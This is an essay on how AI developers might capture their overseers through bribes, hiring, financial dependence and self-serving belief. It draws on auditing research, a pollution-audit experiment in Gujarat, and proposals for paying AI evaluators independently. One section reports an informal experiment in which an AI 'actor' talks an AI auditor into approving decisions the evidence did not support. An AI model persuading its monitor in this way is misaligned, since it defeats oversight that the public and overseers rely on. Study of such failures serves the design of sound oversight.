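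Each person the head tries to bribe also becomes a witness. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist Grimes tried to estimate how quickly groups of different sizes leak secrets. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have been exposed long ago. His model assumes that each conspirator has the same small chance of revealing the secret each year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak exposes the conspiracy.

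If that chance is *p* and there are *N* conspirators, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes calls this φ, and the probability of exposure within *t* years is 1 − e^(−φ*t*). He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. The first two cases give about 4 leaks per million people per year, and the FBI case gives about 60 times as many.

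At these rates, a small panel's size gives it almost no protection. Five bribed reviewers would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure over five years at the lower rate, and a 0.6 percent chance at the FBI rate. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand or more people soon fail, but this depends heavily on which rate is right. Over ten years, a thousand people would have an 89 percent chance of exposure at the FBI rate, and a 4 percent chance at the lower rate, which he used in his own calculations.

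Neither rate is well founded. Grimes did not know how many people were in on each secret, so he used the total staff of the organisations involved, including all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency. This makes each person look more discreet than they were. But he could only study secrets that came out, and including the ones that never did would have lowered his estimate.

A fixed rate also leaves out people's reasons for talking. In *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022), the philosopher Dentith draws on Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when its members would gain a lot and lose little by exposing it. Those gains and losses can change, for instance when a new government takes office or the conspirators start to threaten one another, so the absence of a leak is only weak evidence that there is nothing to hide. A company could therefore influence its own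 leak rate, since severe secrecy agreements would lower it and legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers would raise it.

The FBI case also shows that objecting to a problem inside an organisation is very different from exposing it. Frederic Whitehurst, who eventually made the scandal public, wrote several hundred letters about the faulty tests to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him.

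Grimes's model covers only people who are committed to keeping the secret. It leaves out reviewers who turn down a bribe. They know about the offer but haven't agreed to keep it secret. The more people the head of an AI company tries to bribe, the more likely he is to meet one who refuses and reports him. Yet his cheapest plan, according to Louis-Sidois and Musolff, is to approach nearly everyone.

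The payer could reduce this risk by making each offer in private, but he would then lose the discount. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that a reviewer who sees only her own offer has no reason to believe he has bribed more people than he needs, because he would save money by stopping at the threshold. She therefore has to assume that her vote is decisive and demand full compensation. A panel of five that costs $1.04 million with public offers costs $3 million with private ones. The payer can't buy the panel both cheaply and secretly if his offers are recognisably bribes. But promotions, renewed contracts and early access to models need not look like bribes, so he can openly reward cooperative reviewers with them and keep the discount.

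## The case that money captures overseers without any bribe

Some writers think explicit bribes are rare because companies seldom need them. A company can hire people who already agree with it, and people who rely on it for income or access may hesitate to object. Overseers may also come to believe whatever suits them, or leave it to a colleague to object.

Much of the research behind this view concerns accountants. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, tried to explain why auditors had approved the misleading accounts of companies such as Enron, the American energy firm that went bankrupt in 2001. They argue that most professionals do not notice the pressures that gradually slant their conclusions, a process they call *moral seduction*. They accept that some auditors are corrupt, but think unconscious bias is far more common.

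### Hiring people who already agree

In the forum essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojta Kovarik, a game theorist who works on AI alignment, argues that a company can make a reckless decision even if nearly all its employees would prefer it not to. He imagines an AI company that must either accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world, with no benefit in return, or lose a fifth of its market share for certain. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because the end of the world would cost it no more than bankruptcy.

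A company's hiring can filter out the people who would presumably object to a dangerous gamble. If people's estimates of the danger vary, and the company hires only those who think it low enough to accept, its whole staff will sincerely and mistakenly support the gamble.

This effect could be strong on a panel of five reviewers. Suppose a release would cost each reviewer $1 million, but each of 20 qualified candidates estimates that cost at somewhere between nothing and $2 million, with every amount equally likely. Each candidate also expects some benefit from the release, so she would approve it if she put the cost below $500,000. If the head of the company picks five candidates at random, there is about a 10 percent chance that a majority will approve. If he picks the five with the lowest estimates, the chance rises to 91 percent, even though he bribes nobody and every reviewer votes honestly.

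Kovarik thinks this can happen without a plot. Companies compete, and those that survive tend to have habits, including in hiring and promotion, that protect their profits. He offers his mechanisms as proof that such an outcome is possible and does not claim that they are the main forces at work. He adds that, for all he knows, the overall effect inside AI companies could favour responsible behaviour.

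An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied with his own guesses about which mechanisms matter. He called selective hiring "very real", but in his account people select themselves, since many who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and others join, become very stressed and leave. He doubted another of Kovarik's suggestions, that companies keep people calm by dividing the alarming facts among separate teams. He wrote that teams in a large company barely talk to one another anyway, and he did not think secrecy explained why most of his colleagues were unworried.

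His account covers the whole company, and its safety staff may be different. He also thought that many senior people no longer work mainly for money, because very able people who care mainly about money tend to leave after a few years. If he is right, those senior people may stay more for the chance to do important work than for the pay.

### Depending on the developer

Auditors depend on the companies they audit. Managers usually choose the auditor and can dismiss it, auditors often take jobs with former clients, and accounting firms have earned large sums by selling clients other services. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999 these services made up 66 percent of the major firms' revenue. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Losing a client may end the career of the partner in charge of the account, even if the firm is large enough to survive the loss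 easily.

The evidence that this dependence makes audits worse is less clear. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the research on hiring and firing is only indirect, and that studies are mixed on whether consulting fees bias auditors.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar charge against METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers decide which evaluators can test a model, when they can start and what they must keep confidential. Evaluators and developers also hire from each other and move in the same social circles. According to the author, insiders say evaluators cannot criticise a developer in public without losing access to its models. The author thinks evaluators end up giving the companies free product testing and a better public image.

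The essay also objects to the assumption that developers may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The author thinks developers should first have to prove that their work is safe. Test results protect the public only if the law makes developers act on them. The author argued that no such law existed, and knew of no release that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed.

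The commenter GenericModel answered that relevant laws exist, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had often helped pass them. Another commenter argued that legislators would find it easier to require tests that evaluators already know how to run. Evaluations have also led developers to fix flaws, although fixing a flaw costs much less than cancelling a release.

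GenericModel took the fear of losing access seriously, but objected to judging evaluators by where they had worked or whom they had once lived with. Financial regulators also hire from banks, because few other people understand the subject. The essay's author replied that people hide what they do, so outsiders have to use evidence that is harder to fake, such as social ties. Such ties may make bias more likely, but they can't show that any particular evaluation was wrong. The insiders' claim about access is more relevant, though it would be more convincing if any of them had made it publicly. The author also has a stake in the argument, since the essay recommends that funders consider ControlAI instead.

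### Believing what suits them

Overseers who depend on a company may still be sincere when they side with it. Moore and colleagues describe how an auditor could drift into fraud over four years. In the first year, she lets a borderline accounting practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and she accepts it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third, she approves a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, she is helping to hide what happened. This is a hypothesis about cases like Enron, where some people did see the danger. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had an internal group to enforce its standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations about Enron.

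According to a commenter on Kovarik's essay, employees of AI companies often believe their company must stay ahead because a less responsible competitor would otherwise take its place. This belief may be partly self-serving. The argument may be sound for some of them, but people at several competing companies believe it, and they can't all work for the most responsible one.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors judge the same accounts differently depending on who hired them. They gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, though nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. They asked half to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent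 of the time, and the others 21 percent. If the client made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

The auditors had reason to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. Even so, an imaginary client seems to have changed their judgement. But the accounting rules gave no clear answer in these cases, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show which was closer to the truth. The auditors working for the investor may have been too strict.

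In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 people, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers first gave their clients an opinion, then privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if this private figure was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of accounting and finance professors had given the company.

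Despite this reward for accuracy, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers valued it $4.2 million lower than the professors did, but thought their role had lowered their estimates by only $130,000.

The experimenters also varied how the advisers earned their fees. Some received a fixed sum, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with further business. The fee arrangement had no significant effect on the private estimates. In a third experiment every adviser received a fixed fee, and the private estimates still favoured the client. Advisers who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased than those who did, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

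These results support the idea of self-serving belief but cast some doubt on the claim that money produces it, because people favoured the side they worked for even when they gained nothing by it. Paying an AI evaluator a fixed fee might leave much of the bias in place if she still thinks of the developer as her client. But the sums were small, and with only 56 advisers split among three pay schemes, the second experiment could have missed a moderate effect of money. Moore and colleagues add that nobody in the experiments risked punishment for fraud, and that the advisers may have kept their private figures close to their earlier advice to avoid contradicting themselves.

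### Auditors that cannot be paid

AI systems that check other AI systems have no salary or career to protect, but the system they are checking may still persuade them. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2026), a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes an informal experiment with 150 invented cases about purchasing decisions, requests for exceptions to access rules, and the documents that developers publish about a model's performance. In each case an AI "actor" had made a decision supported by some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy.

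An AI auditor read the case and gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor could then respond before the auditor gave a final verdict. In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall test but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The auditor noticed that the evidence did not settle whether this weakness mattered. The actor admitted this, but argued that the company could certify the model, disclose the weakness and leave the question to later testing.

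In the post, a case counted as a failure if the auditor first objected, the actor supplied no new evidence, and the auditor then approved the decision, with or without caveats. This happened in 12 percent of cases. When the actor could not respond, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polished explanation in place of evidence reduced the failure rate to 4 percent. The remaining failures all concerned the documents about models, and most occurred when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so answer its exact objection.

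The experiment was small, and a 12 percent failure rate across even all 150 cases would mean only 18 failures. If the true rate were 12 percent with or without a response, 25 cases would still produce no failures about 4 percent of the time. Approval was also the wrong answer in every case, so an auditor that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how often hearing from the actor would help an auditor correct a mistaken objection.

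Replacing human overseers with AI may remove the opportunity for bribes without removing every route to capture. A developer that writes the case file and has the last word might win approval through its explanations alone. The post suggests a rule to prevent this: once an auditor has objected that a requirement is unmet, it should approve only after receiving evidence that meets the requirement or explaining why the requirement no longer applies. The post concedes that this rule could be too rigid, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons when they hear the same facts analysed differently.

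### Leaving the objection to someone else

Overseers who see a danger may still go along with it because they expect a refusal to achieve nothing. Kovarik imagines a company that dismisses anyone who objects to a decision and replaces them with someone who will comply. Suppose a release would cost a safety researcher $1 million, and she could stop it only by refusing to sign and losing her job. If she thinks there is a 95 percent chance that her replacement would sign, refusing is worth only $50,000 to her, and she may well lose more than that in salary.

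As with a pivotal offer, the employee goes along because her own choice seems unlikely to matter. But the company doesn't have to promise her anything in secret, since it already pays her. Kovarik notes that carrying out the threat to replace people would hurt the company too, because it takes time and the replacements are likely to be less skilled, or the company would have hired them first. He advises employees not to comply with what they oppose.

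Leogao confirmed that colleagues at OpenAI justify their work by saying that someone else, there or at another company, would do it if they didn't. He did not think the company often fired people for worrying about extinction. He thought most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. If so, the company may lose its critics without threatening them.

Responsibility can also blur between an auditor and the company it audits, because the company prepares the accounts and the auditor only has to accept them. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. But in their own test with professional auditors, it made no significant difference whether the auditors worked out the correct figures before or after seeing the company's version.

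### Telling capture from honest agreement

An overseer captured in this way is hard to tell apart from one who honestly agrees with the developer. Both may approve a release and say sincerely that money did not affect their judgement. Kovarik himself warned in a comment on his essay that if a search for bias finds nothing, a critic can always suggest a more indirect form of it, and may end up hunting for bias that does not exist.

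In 2000 the accounting industry told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that there was no evidence that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues reply that unconscious bias would leave no incriminating memo, and they compare proving that it affected one audit to proving that smoking caused one person's cancer. But researchers can show that smoking causes cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, and a similar comparison could test for capture. Researchers could randomly assign evaluators to two groups and give both the same evidence about an AI model, with the developer as the client for one group and an insurer as the client for the other. If the first group reported fewer dangers, the client would be the likely reason, even if all the evaluators were sincere.

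The direction of evaluators' errors can also be a sign of capture. Honest evaluators should overestimate a danger about as often as they underestimate it, while captured ones should mostly err in the developer's favour. To test this, evaluators would have to record their predictions before a release, and someone would have to check them against what happened later. If evaluators also wrote down their verdict before the developer responded, others could check whether evidence or persuasion changed their minds.

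To distinguish selection from self-serving belief, a researcher would need to know what safety staff thought before they joined the company. If they were already unworried, their salaries did not change their minds, though the company may have hired them because they were unworried. If their worries faded after they joined, self-serving belief becomes more plausible. But they may also have learned something reassuring, so the researcher would need to check whether outsiders with the same information also became less worried.

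The view would look weaker if evaluators reported the same dangers whoever hired them, or if their errors were as often too strict as too lenient. Moore and colleagues also predict that professionals usually slip into misconduct gradually, so a record full of sudden, deliberate lapses would be evidence against their account and for ordinary bribery.

Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence reformers should wait for. Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued that people should trust the auditing profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like his to protect its own income.

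## The case for changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Audit reformers argue that auditors favour the companies they check because those companies choose them, pay them and can replace them. If so, handing those powers to someone else should make audits more honest, even with the same auditors.

Reformers often point to the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate the safety of mortgage bundles before the 2008 financial crisis. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency went to another, and how ratings stopped reflecting risk. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid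 by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business to lose.

That comparison can't rule out other differences between the companies. Duflo and colleagues offer stronger evidence from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit an audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its water and air. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from checking the same factory for more than three years in a row, required its teams to renew their certificates every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed a false report.

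These safeguards achieved little. Factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, and the average price was about $480. Taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them about $900 per audit from a central fund, regardless of what they found. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat one in five of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

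In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how close an auditor's readings came to the engineers' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700. Average pay stayed the same.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported roughly 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 56 percent were. For soot and dust, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, low enough to pass but not suspiciously low. Only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

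The new system cut these false passes by about 80 percent, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. But some false reporting remained. Auditors still placed 39 percent of soot and dust readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting firms that were more honest.

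About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small reduction in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

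The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was only slightly above the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish the pollution they revealed.

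Gujarat's regulator approved a similar reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. The reform combined random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic experts.

### How much the payer mattered

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. At the factories in the new system, the owners stopped choosing and paying auditors at the same time as the fee nearly doubled and the engineers began their checks. The experiment had too few factories to test each change separately.

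Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. If the fee rose but nobody checked the results, auditors could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory.

Some evidence suggests that checks and rewards mattered apart from who chose and paid the auditor. Under the new system, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The payer had not changed, although something else might have happened at the same time. There are also signs that after the engineers rechecked an audit firm's work, the firm became more accurate at factories that still chose and paid it. If that finding holds up, the prospect of a check can make auditors more honest even when the company they audit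 pays them.

A larger experiment could separate these effects with four groups. One would keep the old system, one would change only who chose and paid the auditor, one would add only the checks, and one would make both changes.

The Gujarat auditors' misconduct was also cruder than the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described. Many auditors appear to have invented numbers, which a second measurement can expose. An AI evaluator who sincerely underestimates a danger may keep doing so no matter who pays her, and there may be no simple measurement to prove her wrong.

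Paying auditors from a central fund and rechecking their reports can together raise the price of a bribe. Suppose an AI auditor expects to earn $2 million from future work. If the developer would drop her after a critical report, she could lose that money by being honest, so she has a reason to be lenient even without a bribe. If a central fund instead assigns the work and bars anyone it catches filing a false report, she risks the $2 million by being lenient. With a one in five chance that a recheck exposes her, a false report would cost her $400,000 on average, and the developer would have to offer more than that to bribe her. A bribe of that size would deter a small company, but a leading developer could still afford it.

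### Rewarding auditors for what they catch

A central payer must also decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) argues that paying auditors for each fault they find would leave AI companies almost unchecked.

In this model of the audit market, each auditor first decides whether to be thorough or superficial. A thorough auditor invests in good tests and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a superficial one catches none. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. The government cannot directly tell the two kinds apart.

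The model compares two ways of paying auditors. With a bounty, an auditor earns money only by catching an unsafe company. Under the alternative, which Bova et al. call *vigilant incentives*, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows what auditors earn if thorough work costs 1 unit and the government's payment is 1.2 units.

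| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough auditor | Bounty: superficial auditor | Repayable fee: thorough auditor | Repayable fee: superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row shows why bounties fail. A thorough auditor frightens companies into behaving safely, so she catches nobody and earns no bounty to cover the cost of her tests. A superficial auditor also catches nobody, but has spent nothing. With a repayable fee, the thorough auditor keeps her payment because the companies are safe, while the superficial auditor has to return hers.

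Bova et al. simulate what happens when auditors and companies gradually copy their more successful peers. With bounties, auditors stop testing thoroughly and companies behave as if there were no audits. With repayable fees, many auditors become thorough in the cases that matter most, where competition pushes companies to take risks society would rather they avoided.

Repayable fees do not solve the problem completely. Once companies are always safe, superficial auditors earn more than thorough ones (the top row), so auditors may grow complacent and unsafe companies may return. If companies ignore the auditors altogether (the bottom row), the payment would have to rise from 1.2 to about 2.8 before thorough work earned more than superficial work. Payments that large could also make auditors thorough when the risks are low, which would slow harmless work.

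The government must also find out when an auditor has missed something. If an AI system's dangerous ability stays hidden, the auditor keeps her fee, and if a disaster reveals it, recovering the fee does little to make up for the harm. The model also assumes that companies know how thorough their auditor is. If they didn't, they would find it harder to adapt, and bounties might work better. Paying auditors also has smaller benefits with ten AI companies than with fifty, and there are fewer than ten at the frontier.

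This model concerns effort more than corruption, since nobody in it takes bribes. But it is a warning for any foundation or insurer that hopes to protect the public cheaply by paying only for evidence that stops a dangerous release. If the reward works as a deterrent, the people looking for that evidence will rarely earn anything. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by paying every auditor and rewarding accuracy, so an auditor at a clean factory could still earn the highest rate.

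### Proposals for AI

Reformers disagree about how much control to take from AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the terms of engagement to make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, and would require a waiting period before people moved between developers and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

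Kalkar and colleagues would go further. They write about independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The law would make developers pay into a common fund, much as American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 towards the official review of their products. A separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them from the fund.

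| | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer, within standard terms | The fund's administrator |
| Who pays | Not settled, but auditors should depend less on the developer | Developers, through compulsory fees to a common fund |
| What auditors must disclose | Financial relationships with the developer | Conflicts of interest, and any gaps in the evidence they received |
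| Who can remove an auditor from the profession | The oversight body | The oversight body |

Kalkar and colleagues would also bar from an evaluation anyone who directly owns shares in the developer, or whose immediate relative does. They take this rule from 2025 guidance by Stosz and colleagues. An evaluator might still own part of a developer through an investment fund.

Under the pooled fund, evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a plan and a price. A committee would first reject any evaluators that lacked the necessary skills or security, then compare the prices of the rest. The developer could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators as they finished each stage of the work. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults, and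 they could not sell the developer advice on fixing those faults.

A developer could still refuse to hand over evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access. These measures matter because an evaluator may worry more about losing access to a model than about losing a fee.

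Developers would still provide the money, but they would no longer decide who received it or how much. Meta gave up only some of this control when it set up its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust and cannot take the money back, and separate trustees must agree before a board member loses her contract. But the board depends on Meta to add money from time to time. Although the company cannot easily punish one overseer, it could let the whole board run out of funds, an option that compulsory fees would remove.

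Four members of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation wrote the pooled-fund proposal, and their field would benefit from such a fund. They acknowledge that many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

### Laws and voluntary promises

The American laws adopted in 2026 are more cautious. Kalkar and colleagues describe them as dealing mainly with who may act as an auditor, and less with who hires one.

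Illinois has the strictest requirement. Its law SB 315, adopted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an outside audit for catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. If a firm that earns most of its income from a developer's audit fees counts as independent, Illinois could repeat Gujarat's original mistake of requiring audits but letting factories choose and pay their own auditors.

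California's SB 813, adopted in September 2026, lets evaluators apply for official recognition by showing a state agency that they have expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use recognised evaluators. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Recognition alone is weak protection, since the US government had also recognised the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before 2008.

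Connecticut will approve up to five evaluators in a pilot scheme, and companies that pass an evaluation may be able to use the result in their defence if they are sued. This gives companies a reason to be evaluated, but also to look for a lenient evaluator.

Two federal proposals would require federally licensed evaluators to audit frontier developers or their models every six months. One of them would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might encourage more people to do the work, but it would also give careless or compliant evaluators less to fear.

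The European Union's AI Act also requires audits of certain AI systems. Bova et al. class these as *governance audits*, which check whether a company follows the right procedures. Such an audit might confirm that a developer had tested a model, but not whether the tests were any good.

Leading developers and the Trump administration have backed a voluntary accord. Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of the present system, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators, and fear that it will reduce the value of independent checks.

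In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's, to examine models before release. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. These evaluators may learn much more than an outsider who receives a model for a few days. But the developer can change the terms they work under, and disagreements have already arisen over what they may publish. In October Anthropic said it would give evaluators enough access to "meaningfully evaluate risks", a promise that Kalkar and colleagues consider vague.

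Anthropic also circulated a draft law in Congress that October. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Gujarat's regulator also saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and only they cleaned up. With a threshold this high, an honest report of a lesser danger might have little effect on a developer.

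### Winning over the central payer

A developer that can no longer influence auditors directly may try to influence whoever assigns them. This could be easier, because one friendly administrator could send it lenient auditors for years. Duflo and colleagues raised a similar concern about Gujarat, where the benefits might fade if the engineers who rechecked the audits began to collude with the auditors.

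Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work among several bodies. One would decide which evaluators qualify, and the fund's administrator, under separate management, would assign and pay them. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and outside accountants would check its books every year. They also suggest the oversight body might sit outside government, to protect it from political changes and limits on its funding.

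The committee that oversees assignments would still be small, and a developer could try to win over its members as it would a panel of reviewers. If the committee decided by majority, five members might cost barely more to bribe than one official, under the assumptions of Louis-Sidois and Musolff.

When a lottery assigns auditors, as in Gujarat, a developer has nobody to bribe for a lenient one. However, Gujarat's certified auditors all took the same standard measurements, so it mattered little which of them visited a factory. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rarer skills. A committee could list the qualified evaluators for each kind of test, and a lottery could choose among them. The developer might then try to influence the list, but it could not be sure which evaluator it would get.

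### Too few auditors

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions and offered to do more of the new audits than the researchers needed. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues note that many of them share professional and social circles with the developers' staff. If only two organisations can run a particular test, and both are close to the developer, choosing between them at random will not help much.

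A waiting period, like a ban on owning shares, can make the shortage worse because it keeps former employees out of audit work when their knowledge is most up to date.

A shortage of auditors also weakens the threat to bar dishonest ones. The auditor with $2 million in future earnings would want at least $400,000 to file a false report if the fund always barred the people it caught. If she thought she had only a 50% chance of being barred if caught, because the fund had nobody to replace her, her minimum would fall to $200,000.

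Duflo and colleagues note that a market with few auditors can have an advantage, because large firms have more reputation to protect. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without supervision. They also suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. Longer assignments would suit frontier AI, but they would also give evaluators and developers more time to become friendly.

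Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the common fund on training and on grants for new evaluators. They would let several organisations share work that needs more expertise than any one of them has. But new evaluators will take time to train, and Illinois will require its first audits in 2028.

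## What each person expects the others to do

Even an auditor whom the developer neither chooses nor pays has to guess what other overseers will do. If she alone refuses to approve a dangerous model, she may lose her access to the company's systems, and the release may go ahead anyway. If most of the others refuse too, the developer can't easily replace them all and may have to give in. So refusing is worthwhile for each overseer only if enough others refuse, and a payer who makes them doubt one another may need very little money.

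### A crowd of a hundred people

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a *personal threshold*, the number of others she must see rioting before she joins. (This is different from the threshold in a voting rule.) The personal thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1, then the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

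Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter.

He expected strikes to work the same way, with untenured teachers waiting for more colleagues to commit than tenured ones would. Suppose the 100 people are an AI company's safety staff, deciding whether to refuse to work on a release. If the head of the company bribes the person with a threshold of 1 to work on it, 98 others will work on it without a bribe. But if he pays the person with a threshold of 50 instead, 50 people will still refuse, and he may have no way to find out who has which threshold.

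Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what the group does. A newspaper would call his first crowd radicals and his second solid citizens with one troublemaker, though only one person differs between them. Similarly, a company's board that sees one refusal among 100 staff can't conclude that the other 99 think the model is safe.

This result depends on everyone following her threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes join too early, hesitate or drop out again. A little of this randomness made the outcome much less sensitive to one missing person, and could start a cascade without an instigator. At one of their noise levels, someone who needs to see two refusers out of 100 but sees only one has a 45 percent chance of joining anyway, so somebody is likely to join early and keep the cascade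 going.

Chance helps a small panel much less. The simulation measures thresholds as percentages of the group, so one missing person in a panel of five leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. By the same formula, the next person has only about a 2 percent chance of joining each time she reconsiders. Macy and Evtushenko assumed these noise levels and did not measure them in real people, but they found that chance matters more as groups grow.

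Which colleagues a person can see also matters. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) studies people who respond only to those they are connected to. If each person needs the same number of refusing contacts to keep refusing, the largest group that can last is what remains after removing everyone with too few contacts, then everyone who now has too few, and so on until everyone left has enough.

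Suppose five evaluators will each refuse only if at least two of their contacts do. If they form a ring, in which each knows only two others, the payer needs to buy only one to end the refusal. Her two neighbours are then left with one refusing contact each, so they give up, and the other two follow. If all five know one another, the payer has to buy three, because after he buys two, the remaining three each still have two refusing contacts. Confidential contracts that keep evaluators apart therefore help the payer.

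### How a little doubt decides the outcome

A simple game shows how much money it takes to stop a refusal in a large group. The refusal succeeds if at least a share *k* of the group refuses. Each person who refuses gives up *c*, perhaps in lost work, and gains *B* if the refusal succeeds. Anyone who does not refuse receives a payment *t*.

| | At least *k* refuse | Fewer than *k* refuse |
|---|---|---|
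| She refuses | *B* − *c* | −*c* |
| She goes along | *t* | *t* |

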